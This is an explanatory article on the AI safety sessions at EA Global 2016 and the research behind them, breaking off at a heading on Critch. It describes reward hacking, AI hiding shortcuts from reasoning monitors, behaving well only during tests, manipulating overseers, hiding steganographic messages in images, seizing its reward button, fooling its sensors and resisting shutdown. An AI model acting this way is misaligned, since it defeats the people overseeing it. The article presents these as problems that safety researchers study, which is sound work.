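# AI safety and strategy talks at EA Global 2016 in Berkeley

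## The conference, its programme and its recordings

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find and act on the best ways to help others. Its members work on problems including malaria, factory farming and the dangers of new technology, and according to the movement's own introduction, *What are the best ways to help others?*, they often disagree about which matters most. They compare such problems to decide which deserve more money and work, a process they call cause prioritisation. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs the movement's main conference, EA Global, which in 2016 took place at the University of California, Berkeley, on 5–7 August. CEA filmed many of the sessions and put them on YouTube, including a few about artificial intelligence.

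Readers need some vocabulary to follow those sessions. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people, and AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably do what their designers or users intend. Two organisations also come up repeatedly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Berkeley nonprofit that in 2016 did mathematical research on alignment; MIRI (2016) described its subject as "smarter-than-human artificial intelligence systems". Open Philanthropy is a funder backed mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It was called the Open Philanthropy Project in 2016 and has been called Coefficient Giving since November 2025. Open Philanthropy's own term, transformative AI, means any AI that brings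 about a change comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution.

### The dispute over the 2015 conference

The organisers planned the Berkeley programme partly in reaction to the previous year. EA Global 2015 ran from 31 July to 2 August at Google's offices in Mountain View, California, and its most publicised session was a panel on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The speakers were Elon Musk, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Nate Soares of MIRI. Dylan Matthews, then a journalist at Vox, called it the "most hyped event" of the weekend, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015). The panel is one of the sessions with no recording in jefftk's index *EA Global Videos* (2015). The index also lists talks on poverty, animal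 advocacy, policy and running a local chapter, so AI took up a modest part of the timetable, though it seems to have taken up much more of the informal conversation.

In Vox's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity*, Matthews worried that a movement once mostly about global poverty was turning into one that funded computer science research to prevent an AI apocalypse. He attributed this to the movement's makeup. He described it as very white, very male and full of tech workers, and wrote that "the computer science majors have convinced each other" that their own subject was the way to save the world. Several attendees had told him that global poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison.

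Matthews also attacked the arithmetic behind that remark. Bostrom had estimated that the future could hold 10⁵² human lives of a century each, if people settle other solar systems and learn to emulate brains on computers. With a number that large, even a tiny cut in the risk of extinction outweighs saving a billion people now. Matthews objected that the case for giving depends on knowing how tiny the cut is, which he did not believe anyone could. If $1,000 given to MIRI lowers the risk by one part in 10¹⁷, it saves an astronomical number of expected lives. If the true figure has some fifty more zeroes, it saves a tiny fraction of one.

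Scott Alexander was among those who replied quickly. His Slate Star Codex post *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) disputed the smaller number, which he read as 10⁻⁶⁶. He calculated a 10⁻⁶⁵ chance that a researcher would be swept up by a tornado, struck by a meteorite and blown up by terrorists just as a Trump–Sanders election ended in a tie and he won the lottery for the second time running. Accepting Matthews's figure would mean thinking this ten times as likely as a donation to AI safety working. Alexander added that people worried about AI seldom rely on the argument from tiny probabilities.

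Ryan Carey made a related point in *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*. Matthews had given reasons to be unsure about AI, and Carey thought that someone who is merely unsure should guess a probability nearer to one half than to 10⁻¹⁵. He quoted Robert Wiblin's comparison with volunteering for a US presidential campaign, which nobody calls irrational just because the chance of swinging the result is between one in 100,000 and one in ten million. Some readers were not satisfied. One, who had been at the conference, confirmed that people there did argue from tiny probabilities, and another asked for evidence that anyone had a credible chance of changing the outcome. The second reader's question was the better one, because Alexander had ruled out 10⁻⁶⁶ but left open whether the real figure for a given donation is one in a thousand or one in a trillion.

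Michelle Hutchinson and a colleague at CEA answered the broader charge in *Effective altruism is a big tent*. They wrote that members focused on AI were a minority, and that dismissing the suffering of poor people was "not defensible". They pointed out that the talk just before the Musk panel was by Jacquelline Fuller, who directed $100 million a year of Google's giving towards causes such as education and development. They called the concern about AI speculative, but thought that more than zero people should already be working on it because institutions change more slowly than technology. In December 2015, Wiblin responded to the jibe about computer science majors in *No, CS majors didn't delude themselves*, writing that the early adopters had more often been mathematicians, philosophers and interdisciplinary researchers.

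Matthews has since changed his mind. In April 2026 he wrote, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, that it was "extremely, extremely obvious" he had been wrong. He had been sceptical because mainstream institutions were silent, and he assumed that computer scientists and insurers would have been preparing if the danger were real. He now thinks those institutions were poor at prediction. By then he worked for Coefficient Giving, which has an obvious stake in the question, though he gives his reasons in enough detail for readers to judge them independently. He retracts his dismissal of the technology, but he does not say that the AI advocates of 2015 had every detail right, and he notes that they disagreed among themselves.

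### Berkeley, August 2016

Amy Labenz, the executive producer of the 2016 conference, wrote in her review of the event that Musk had taken part in an AI "side event". The team had then featured him so heavily in its marketing that he became the face of the whole weekend. She thought this had contributed greatly to the impression that the conference was about technology and AI risk, which the team had never intended. Attendees had also complained that earlier events were too focused on specific causes.

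The team's third goal for the 2016 conference, besides making connections and immersing people in EA ideas, was to develop the movement as an intellectual community, with some modesty and self-skepticism. Labenz expected new high-priority causes to keep emerging and wanted the community to keep comparing them. Her team chose not to pursue famous speakers, but the lack of another speaker as famous as Musk was also partly luck, since Labenz admits that several well-known people were interested and could not make the dates.

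EA Global 2016 was the effective altruism movement's largest gathering up to then. The *EA Newsletter* (2016) of 2 September put attendance at 1,052. Labenz reports 2,152 applications for a target of 1,000 places, about 80 speakers, and a budget of around $250,000, excluding staff time and travel. The conference had three stages, three workshop rooms and five discussion rooms. The largest sessions were in Zellerbach Hall and the Pauley Ballroom, and the smaller ones were in rooms such as the Senate Chambers, Bay View and Eshleman Hall.

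### The opening keynote

Toby Ord and Will MacAskill, the Oxford philosophers who founded the pledge organisation Giving What We Can in 2009, opened Saturday's programme. Ord spoke about the past. He traced the movement's ideas back through utilitarianism and the Enlightenment to the scientific revolution, then asked why, if these ideas were any good, nobody had acted on them earlier. Part of his answer was that the opportunities are recent. Modern aid to poor countries began in the 1950s, and factory farming became widespread only in the 1960s.

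He treated existential risk the same way. He said natural risks come to less than a tenth of a percent per century, which is still significant but small. Humanity first gained the power to destroy itself in the 1950s and 60s, when the United States and the Soviet Union built up stockpiles of thermonuclear weapons, and this human-made risk was much greater than the natural one. Ord presented concern about existential risk as a generalisation of the anti-nuclear movement. He argued that people who had worried about the bomb should also worry about "the next technology like that", which he did not name.

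MacAskill spoke about the present and the future. He said that the charity evaluator GiveWell had moved more than $100 million to its top charities that year, and that Giving What We Can had grown from 23 founding members to almost 2,000. He then imagined the movement continuing to double every 18 months for another decade or two, though he conceded that this was very unlikely. He suggested that most of the value of such growth might come from moral progress. Aristotle spent his life thinking about ethics and never saw that keeping slaves was wrong. Every generation has had such blind spots, so the present one presumably has them too.

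From this he drew the idea that people remember from the talk, "Cause X", his name for a problem that is among the most important moral problems of the time but that nobody has yet clearly conceived. It might sound laughable today, as animal welfare and existential risk would have 200 years ago, or it might be a problem that people already know about but neglect for bad reasons. MacAskill thought that finding it could be one of the most important aims of the movement, which had already identified existential risk as a cause.

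MacAskill described effective altruism as an intellectual project, a method for pursuing a question rather than a fixed list of causes or charities. He asked everyone to pick the most important issue on which they might be badly wrong and to look for the talk or person that could change their mind. His examples of promising questions were whether gene editing could end malaria, meat substitutes could end factory farming, and better forecasting could predict geopolitical events. Neither speaker named AI in the keynote. In Labenz's closing survey, a large majority of the 255 respondents listed at least one subject on which they had changed their minds, though she warns that the survey's design may have encouraged that answer.

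### The AI sessions

The days, rooms and speakers in the table come from the online schedule of EA Global (2016).

| Session | Day, time and room | Speakers | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using machine learning to address AI risk (MIRI) | Saturday 2:20 pm, Bay View | Jessica Taylor | Text: MIRI's later written version |
| Logical induction: progress in AI alignment (MIRI) | Saturday 4:00 pm, Bay View | Andrew Critch | Video |
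| Suffering-focused AI safety (Foundational Research Institute) | Saturday 5:40 pm, Eshleman Hall 338 | Ruairi Donnelly, Lukas Gloor, Caspar Oesterheld | Schedule entry; a report by Gloor with the same title |
| Risks and benefits of advanced AI (panel) | Sunday 9:00 am, Zellerbach Hall | Riva-Melissa Tez, Dario Amodei, Daniel Dewey, Dileep George, Toby Ord, Max Tegmark | Video, published under Tegmark's name |
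| Open Philanthropy Project Q&A | Sunday 10:20 am, Tilden Room | Nick Beckstead | Schedule entry |
| Concrete problems in AI safety | Sunday 11:00 am, Senate Chambers | Christopher Olah | Schedule entry; the 2016 paper with the same title |

The schedule records what the organisers planned, so it is imperfect evidence of what took place. Labenz concedes that the team changed the programme at the last minute and communicated the changes badly, and the entry for the opening keynote names only MacAskill, although Ord gave half of it. The schedule is the only evidence for Beckstead's session, whose title does not mention AI. The table includes the session because Beckstead worked for the funder whose AI grants were then growing.

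The session on suffering is better documented. The Foundational Research Institute studied ways to reduce suffering, including in the far future, and two months before the conference it published a report by one of the three speakers. In *Suffering-focused AI safety*, Gloor (2016) observes that some futures in which uncontrolled AI destroys humanity are worse than others, because they may differ enormously in how much suffering they contain. He therefore proposes identifying the futures people least want and avoiding them, whereas others aim at one ideal future. He calls this approach "fail-safe" and thinks it promising because avoiding the worst may be much easier than getting everything right. How closely the session followed the report is unknown.

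The table omits two other talks that may have covered AI. Jason Matheny, who directed IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, spoke on government-driven science and technology. He had earlier worked on existential risk at Oxford, but CEA published his talk with a biography and no transcript, and neither the title nor the biography mentions AI. EA Global's schedule also lists "Predicting the Future of Technology" by the economist Robin Hanson. His 2016 book, *The Age of Em*, imagines an economy run by software copies of human brains, so he may well have discussed AI, but no surviving record confirms it.

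No complete programme survives in one place, but five attendees' saved schedules together list about 70 different sessions, excluding meals and receptions. Five of the 70 have AI in the title or are clearly about it. EA Global's schedule also lists an hour in which three MIRI staff took questions at a table, and a few more sessions were on related topics, such as a workshop on careers in existential risk. Global poverty and animal welfare each had about as many sessions as AI. The largest group, by a clear margin, dealt with methods of thinking, including forecasting, estimation, handling disagreement and the replication crisis in science. EA Global's schedule also lists sessions with the astronomer Martin Rees on the responsibility of scientists and the psychologist Irene Pepperberg on the minds of parrots.

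The count is rough because it relies on the sessions five people saved. They are not a random sample, and any session none of them saved is missing. Still, AI had one panel in the largest hall, at nine on a Sunday morning, and its other sessions were in smaller rooms. AI was much less prominent than it had been in 2015, the year of the Musk panel.

### The recordings

According to Labenz, CEA recorded every talk on the two main stages so that people could go to workshops without missing anything. As a result, some of the recorded talks had embarrassingly small audiences. There are also videos from other rooms, including Critch's talk in Bay View, which was used mostly for workshops, and two talks in the Senate Chambers, where Olah spoke.

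The total number of videos is uncertain. The *EA Newsletter* reported 25 online by 2 September, with more to follow in the coming weeks. The EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, has 30 pages for talks from the conference, and a later link to the YouTube playlist points to its 32nd item, so there were probably at least 32 videos. Two of the Forum pages are about AI, one for Critch's talk and one for the talk under Tegmark's name. Olah's and Taylor's talks have no Forum page. The Forum dates all 30 pages to 5 or 6 August, even for talks given on the 7th, so the schedule is the only guide to when people spoke.

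Many of these pages have a video but no text. EA Global's page for MacAskill's closing session has a one-line summary and a note that a transcript may follow. Press coverage adds little, probably because of a quarrel the year before. The 2015 conference was on the record for journalists, and Matthews recalls that the organisers dropped that rule for all later events because of what he had done. Most accounts of the Berkeley conference come from people inside the movement or close to it, including Tegmark's own organisation, the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from powerful technologies. Its *FLI August, 2016 Newsletter* (2016) records that he made a web page on common myths about advanced AI as part of his talk.

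## The panel on advanced AI and the talk on concrete safety problems

### The panellists

Six people took part in the Sunday panel, "Risks and Benefits of Advanced AI". Max Tegmark was a physicist at MIT and a founder of the Future of Life Institute, which later collected signatures for a Statement on Superintelligence. Dario Amodei moved that summer from Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, to OpenAI, then a young nonprofit laboratory. He was also a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy, and in 2021 he co-founded the AI company Anthropic, which he still runs. Daniel Dewey handled Open Philanthropy's grants on AI risk. Toby Ord worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and had given half of the opening keynote the day before. He later wrote *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential risk.

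The other two came from business. Dileep George was chief technology officer of Vicarious, which he had co-founded in 2010 to develop algorithms leading towards human-level intelligence. According to the World Economic Forum's *Dileep George*, the company became famous in 2013 for software that solved CAPTCHAs, the distorted-text puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. Riva-Melissa Tez had co-founded Permutation Ventures, which NEXT Conference's *Riva-Melissa Tez* describes as a fund for early-stage AI companies. She later became a senior director at Intel, according to AI Council's *Riva-Melissa Tez*.

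Tez probably moderated, though the schedule does not list her as moderator. Her name comes first and the other five follow in alphabetical order. EA Global listed the panels on the replication crisis and on meat substitutes in the same way, with Julia Galef and Claire Zabel ahead of an alphabetical list.

The video, published under Tegmark's name as *Risks and Benefits of Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, runs for 75 minutes. The next event in the hall began 80 minutes after the panel did, so the video probably contains the whole session. The Future of Life Institute mentioned Tegmark's "own talk" at the conference, so he may have opened with a presentation. No transcript or attendee's account of the panel appears to exist, so the views below come from what the panellists wrote or said elsewhere, mostly in 2016.

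Dewey and Tegmark had already published together. In February, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) wrote in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* that success in AI could bring unprecedented benefits, so researchers should study how to get the most from it while avoiding the pitfalls. A year after the panel, Dewey (2017), in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguished misalignment risks, which concern whether AI systems will reliably do what people want, from strategic risks, which concern how powerful actors will respond as AI advances. He may not yet have drawn the distinction that way in Berkeley.

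George's views are the hardest to reconstruct. This is unfortunate because he was the only panellist who had founded a company to build human-level AI, so he was perhaps the most likely to disagree with the others.

### Tegmark's myths

The list of myths that Tegmark made for his talk is still online as the Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*. The page has no date, and its reading list now includes items from 2017 and later, so the wording may have changed since the conference.

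The first myths are about timing. Tegmark thinks nobody can be sure whether superhuman AI will arrive this century. He cites John McCarthy and three colleagues as an example of excessive optimism, because they proposed that ten men could make significant progress on language, abstract concepts and self-improving machines in two months of 1956. His example of excessive scepticism is the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. When AI researchers at a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico estimated when human-level AI would arrive, the median answer was 2045, but some guessed hundreds of years or more. Tegmark concludes that the experts don't know. He wants safety research to begin well before anyone needs the answers, because the problems might take decades to solve.

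Tegmark argues that people should worry about AI's competence, and he calls the idea that the danger comes from machines turning evil another myth. A superintelligent AI would be very good at achieving its goals, and if those goals differed from ours, it could harm us without any malice. He compares this to people who build a hydroelectric dam where there happens to be an anthill, though they have nothing against ants. For the same reason, he considers consciousness irrelevant to the risk, just as someone fleeing a heat-seeking missile wouldn't care whether it feels a sense of purpose.

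Tegmark also blames the press for making people think of robots. He argues that a misaligned superintelligence would need only an internet connection, because it could outsmart financial markets, manipulate leaders or pay people to work for it without their realising it.

The anthill example shows how an AI could do harm through indifference, but it gives no reason to expect that engineers would get the goals wrong. Amodei and Olah try to give one in their paper, discussed below. Tegmark's case for funding the research is more modest than the one Matthews had attacked a year earlier, which relied on multiplying a tiny probability by an astronomical number of future lives. Tegmark compares funding the research to buying home insurance, which is worthwhile if the chance of a fire isn't negligible.

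### Amodei on near-term and long-term safety

Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher then at the Chinese company Baidu, had compared worrying about long-term AI risk to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Tegmark thought the remark gave the wrong impression of Ng, who did care about safety but expected advanced AI to take longer and so put short-term problems first. The remark came up again in *Transcript* (Conn, 2016), a conversation between Amodei and Seth Baum, director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, published on 31 August by Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute. Conn had watched four White House symposia on AI that summer. Speakers had insisted on discussing only short-term issues, but had then described problems of control, transparency and bias that seemed to her to matter for advanced AI as well.

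Amodei told Baum that his interest in safety began with ordinary failures. A speech recogniser trained on unaccented Americans in quiet rooms did terribly on accents and background noise. Google's photo software had labelled people of colour as gorillas, which he blamed on a flawed classifier and unrepresentative training data. He was now working on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards. Engineers were beginning to use it to control physical systems, including the power in Google's data centres, and he expected mistakes in such systems to do more damage.

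He had also read Nick Bostrom and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky on AI that surpasses humans. He found them thought-provoking, but as a researcher he preferred to study systems that people were already building or would build within a few years. He believed the two subjects were connected, because Bostrom's scenarios looked to him like the same technical problems in a system more powerful than humans. He thought work on current systems, if done in the right way, would help with the later ones.

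Amodei described his difference with the AI safety community as "more tactical". He was glad that someone was thinking about extreme scenarios, which he thought might eventually happen. But he wanted problems he could test, so that he could find out which part of a suspected fault was real, adjust the system and test again.

This plan works only if the problems stay much the same as systems become more capable. In 2016 Amodei had an argument that they would but no results, since the paper was an agenda and he was only starting on the experiments. The paper mentions that the plan could fail if a capable enough system recognised a test and behaved well only during it.

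### Olah's session

Christopher Olah, whose session came later that morning, worked at Google Brain and was known for explaining machine learning through visualisations. He and Amodei had contributed equally to the paper the session was named after, and they later co-founded Anthropic with others. By September 2018, when he gave the seminar listed in MIT CSAIL's *Interpretability and Safety* (2018), he was working on interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs.

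No recording of Olah's Berkeley session seems to survive. Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016) includes Amodei's 27 June talk at a workshop on AI safety and control, but doesn't list its title. The paper is therefore the best guide to what Olah probably covered.

Olah (2016) announced the paper on 22 June in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*. He wrote that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative", and that safety concerns needed a basis in real machine learning research. His other co-authors were Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Paul Christiano of Berkeley, John Schulman of OpenAI and Dan Mané of Google Brain.

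### The five problems

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) discusses accidents, defined as cases where a designer had a task in mind but the system produced harmful results that nobody intended. It sorts accidents by where the design went wrong. The designer may have chosen the wrong objective function, the formula that scores how well the system is doing. The objective may be right but impractical to check often. Or the objective may be right, but the system does harm because it is still learning or learned from the wrong data. The paper's running example is an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

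**Negative side effects.** A robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room will knock over a vase in its way if that is quicker. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but cannot list everything else in the building that the robot should leave alone. A general penalty for changing its surroundings would remove the need for a list, but is surprisingly hard to define.

The simplest version penalizes the distance d(sᵢ, s₀) between the present state of the room and its original state. A robot with this penalty would try to prevent all change, including changes made by people. An improved version compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. But doing nothing is not always safe, for instance if the robot is already carrying something heavy.

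Amodei and colleagues also consider penalising the robot's power to affect things, using a measure called empowerment, which is roughly how much information its choice of actions carries about what happens next. But empowerment is a poor measure of how large the robot's effects are. A button that cuts the electricity to a million homes has two settings, so it counts as one bit at most. If someone writes down everything the robot does, the robot has maximum empowerment, though its effect on the world may be trivial. The penalty could even encourage the robot to smash the vase now so that it can't smash it later.

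In **reward hacking**, the robot finds a way to score well without doing the job. If it earns reward for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes, and if it earns reward for each mess it cleans up, it can make more messes. A designer might reward it for using bleach because good cleaning usually takes a lot of bleach, but the robot could then pour the bleach down the drain. The last case illustrates Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. Amodei and colleagues also describe a real case in which an evolutionary algorithm, meant to design a circuit that kept time, instead produced a radio that picked up the regular signals of a nearby computer.

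They suggest several partial remedies. A cap on the total reward removes the incentive for extreme strategies, but a robot with its eyes shut can still reach the cap. A second AI system could search for cases that the first scores highly but a human would score badly, though the second would have to be more capable than the first. Designers could also leave a deliberate loophole as a trip wire and shut the system down if it exploits it.

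The paper predicted that reward hacking would become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex, and developers still have not solved it. Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so developers can check this reasoning for signs of cheating. But penalising a model for what it writes there may teach it to keep taking shortcuts without mentioning them.

**Scalable oversight.** The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep mobile phones. It could always get this right by asking everyone in the office about every object, but nobody would buy a robot that did that, so it needs to learn from a few questions and guess the rest. Amodei told Baum that the guesses can be subtle, since a concert ticket becomes rubbish once the concert is over.

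The paper proposes training agents that see their reward only some of the time. They would have to discover signs of success that are easier to observe, such as the absence of visible dirt, and learn when to trust them. As a first experiment, Amodei and colleagues suggest showing an agent its reward in a random tenth of its attempts at a simple control task and checking whether it learns almost as fast as an agent that always sees its reward.

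**Safe exploration.** A robot has to try new things to learn, but some experiments are dangerous, such as putting a wet mop into an electrical socket. Engineers can program a robot helicopter to make an emergency climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. That works when they know every danger in advance, which is unlikely with a power grid. The robot could also practise in simulation, or experiment freely only where a human or a trusted program could still rescue it. Researchers had already studied this problem more than the other four.

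**Distributional shift.** A robot that learned to clean factories may use chemicals too harsh for an office, or wash the office pets with soap. Amodei and colleagues worry most that the robot may be confident it is doing well. They want a system that usually performs well in new conditions and can detect when it doesn't.

One statistical method weights each training example x by q(x)/p(x), where p is how common such examples were in training and q is how common they are in use. It assumes that the right answer for each input stays the same and only the mix of inputs changes. The weighted estimates become very unreliable when the two mixes differ a lot. The assumption is also impossible to test, so the system could fail without anyone noticing.

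### Reception and criticism

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" let machine learning researchers work on safety without first accepting a theory about superintelligence. Amodei and colleagues state that a productive discussion of accidents doesn't require extreme scenarios, which can make it needlessly speculative. They describe the problems in machine learning terms and, for each one, suggest experiments that a student could begin.

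This mattered because many researchers dismissed concerns about long-term risk. *Notes on the Safety in Artificial Intelligence conference*, an attendee's report on a June 2016 meeting, records a general belief there that human control of future AI was not a serious issue. Yet Amodei told Baum that Oren Etzioni, one of the best-known sceptics of long-term risk, had praised the authors as "the right people asking the right questions", and that people worried about long-term risk had also reacted well. Amodei was describing the reception of his own paper, but Etzioni's scepticism makes it unlikely that his praise came from loyalty to the cause.

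The most detailed criticism came later, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024), which compared three of the five problems with real failures and found that the original paper's categories missed much of what had gone wrong. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while its operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers had a way to review what operators were doing but rarely used it, and federal investigators blamed an "inadequate safety culture", so the crash was not simply a case for better automatic safeguards. In a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the driver could have overridden the car, but he had come to rely on the automation and did not react.

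Raji and Dobbe also discuss a cancer adviser built with IBM's Watson, on which a Texas hospital spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law made patient records unavailable, so the system learned from guidelines and journal articles. Regulators then approved a new drug based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines in response, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. The hospital ended the project before any doctor relied on the tool to treat actual patients.

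The critics add that side effects often fall on people with no say in the design, such as poorly paid workers who label disturbing material and people whose faces end up in training data for facial recognition. This part of the criticism is less fair to the 2016 paper, which supports work on privacy, fairness and economic effects but sets those subjects aside. The car crashes are a stronger objection because they were accidents in the paper's own sense, and investigators traced them largely to managers and drivers, who have no equivalent in the paper's cleaning robot example.

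Other researchers have since broadened the agenda. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) contrasts the 2016 list with a 2022 survey by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who added monitoring of AI systems and the safety of the wider setting where people use them, including cybersecurity.

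## Two MIRI talks on alignment research

Two MIRI researchers spoke on Saturday afternoon, the day before the panel and Olah's session. Jessica Taylor discussed what might go wrong with much more powerful versions of existing machine learning systems. Andrew Critch then presented a mathematical theory of how to reason about statements that nobody has yet proved. Critch had helped write Taylor's research agenda, and Taylor was a co-author of the result that Critch presented.

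### Taylor's goal and assumptions

Taylor later wrote up her talk as MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, which follows her slides closely. The slides, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), have the same title and are dated 6 August. They list 45 minutes for the talk and 15 for questions.

She wanted to know how to train a smarter-than-human AI system to carry out large, useful tasks. By a task she meant a fairly concrete objective in the world, such as curing cancer or building a million houses. Learning human values and then doing whatever people would approve of on reflection was too abstract to count as a task. She hoped that systems limited to tasks would be enough to prevent global catastrophes, and that people could then build more ambitious systems under less time pressure.

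Taylor assumed that future AI systems might be substantially similar to present machine learning systems, that AGI might arrive within about 20 years, and that research on task-directed AI is useful and possible now. She was not confident that all three assumptions were true, but thought them plausible enough to deserve about as much attention as the most likely alternatives. A comment under *MIRI update and fundraising case* described this as a relatively pessimistic scenario, in which there is little time for research and the technology is no better understood than deep learning.

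The assumption about machine learning matters most because it gave Taylor a method, which was to take a present system, imagine it scoring higher and higher on whatever it was trained to do, and ask what would go wrong. Ten years later the assumption looks good, since the leading AI systems are still neural networks and developers still train them partly by reinforcement learning.

### Six problems

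The first problem Taylor described was that people may be unable to judge what a system has done. Suppose an AI writes stories and a human scores them. A very intelligent system might manipulate the human into giving a bad story a high score. A much weaker one could plagiarise, because copying a story is easier than detecting the copy. The story might also contain a secret message. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues), the agenda behind the talk, gives an example of this last danger. If a system encrypts a message and hides it in the least significant bits of a cat picture, even a more intelligent overseer without the key cannot tell it from random noise. Taylor proposed research on "informed oversight", which would train systems to help their overseers, for instance by submitting a list of sources with each story.

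The second problem was ambiguity. If a classifier is trained only on house cats and dogs, its training data doesn't settle whether a wild cat counts as a cat. Taylor wanted the classifier to detect this ambiguity and request clarification, and the most technical part of her talk covered how it could do so.

A system might avoid strange behaviour by imitating people. Engineers can train one system, the imitator, to draw like a human by having a second system, the distinguisher, try to tell its pictures from human ones. But an imitator cleverer than the distinguisher could alter its pictures in inhuman ways too subtle for the distinguisher to detect. Taylor asked how much more capable than the imitator the distinguisher would have to be, and proposed looking for conditions that guarantee faithful imitation.

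Taylor illustrated her fourth problem, specifying goals about the real world, with a robot that makes sandwiches. A human watches and rewards it by pressing a button, but a sufficiently capable robot would get more reward by seizing the button and pressing it itself. Taylor therefore wanted systems whose goal is an actual sandwich rather than a signal that one exists. This is hard to arrange because a robot can also fool its sensors. In the agenda's version, it could put a photograph of a sandwich in front of its camera and a rock of the right weight on its scale. Taylor and colleagues suggest comparing situations by what the robot would observe after further actions, since moving the camera would expose the photograph. A robot that connected its sensors to a virtual world would still pass this test, so they propose also considering how it reached that situation.

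Even a robot that has the right goal may cause harm in pursuing it, which was the fifth problem. Walking over and making a sandwich might succeed 99.9% of the time, but somebody could always switch the robot off. By preventing that, the robot might raise its chances to 99.9999%. Taylor offered three lines of research:

- **Impact measures** would penalise side effects in general, an idea that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also considers. But they may count intended effects too, so a robot that builds a house could reduce its measured impact by keeping the owner out.
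- **Mild optimisation** would make a system stop once it had done well enough. Setting a threshold is not sufficient, since the first plan that meets it may be an extreme one. Taylor had earlier proposed choosing at random from, say, the best 1% of possible actions. That requires a starting range of actions in which a random choice is safe and the best 1% still get the job done.
- **Averting instrumental incentives** would remove the reasons that almost any system has to acquire money or computing power, or to deceive its operators.

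The last problem was edge cases. A tiny or poisonous sandwich may still technically be a sandwich. Taylor showed a picture that a classifier had correctly labelled a panda with 57% confidence. After researchers made a tiny change to it, the classifier labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence. She proposed "conservative concepts", which would exclude anything unusual, even if that meant rejecting some good sandwiches.

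Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that several of these problems overlap with those in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". They chose broader and less explored topics, and they wanted stronger guarantees, for example that a system makes no significant mistakes after a certain period. In ordinary machine learning, a low average error rate is usually enough.

### A learner that asks when it is unsure

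The agenda illustrates ambiguity with an old parable in which the US Army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network does suspiciously well because all the Soviet tanks were photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, so it has learned to recognise the weather. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich told the agenda's authors of a similar case in his laboratory, where a classifier identified insects by the size of the bubbles in the microscope slides.

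Taylor's approach was "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning, which Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh introduced in 2008. The learner keeps every rule that fits the data so far. If those rules agree on a new case, it gives their answer. Otherwise, it refers the case to a human.

The simplest version has a fixed list of candidate rules, one of them true, and a human who always answers correctly. Suppose there are five rules for what counts as a cat, all of which fit the house cats and dogs seen so far. Two rules label a new photograph of a lion as a cat and three do not, so the learner asks the human. The human says it is a cat, and the learner discards the three rules that got it wrong. If the remaining two label a later photograph differently, the learner asks again and is left with the true one.

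Here it needed two questions. It can never need more than four, because it uses a question only when the remaining rules disagree, so each answer eliminates at least one of the four false rules. It also never gives a wrong answer, because the true rule is never eliminated, so any answer the remaining rules all agree on is correct.

The game in Taylor's talk was harder. Each rule gave a probability that a human would call the picture a cat, and the learner lost if its answer was off by more than a small margin ε. When it asked, it saw only the result of a coin flip weighted by the true probability. One flip rarely proves a rule wrong, so the learner has to ask more often and can win with high probability but not with certainty. The method still works if the list of rules is small and finite, or if the rules are linear with few dimensions.

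The guarantee holds only if at least one rule on the list is true. Otherwise, the surviving rules may agree on a wrong answer, and the learner will give it without asking. If every rule in the tank example were about brightness, no photograph would lead the learner to ask the right question. Taylor considered this a serious limitation because the real world is too complicated to be among the hypotheses that a computer can store.

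Long lists of rules are also a problem, because the simple learner might need 999,999 questions for a million rules, and a neural network can represent vastly more rules than that. Taylor and colleagues knew of efficient methods only for simple sets of rules. One existing variant tolerated some cases where no rule was true, but the number of questions it needed could grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even for linear rules.

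Taylor was trying to weaken the requirement that one rule be exactly right. The system starts with probabilities Q over possible rules, while the best probabilities, P, are unknown. She assumed that Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k for every rule f. For example, if k is 10 and a rule has a 50% chance under P, it must have at least a 5% chance under Q. Q can therefore be badly wrong, but it cannot assign a negligible probability to a rule that is likely under P. Early results suggested that a system could do nearly as well as one that used P, while avoiding catastrophes in at least some settings. She described the work as unfinished.

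### Critch on logical induction

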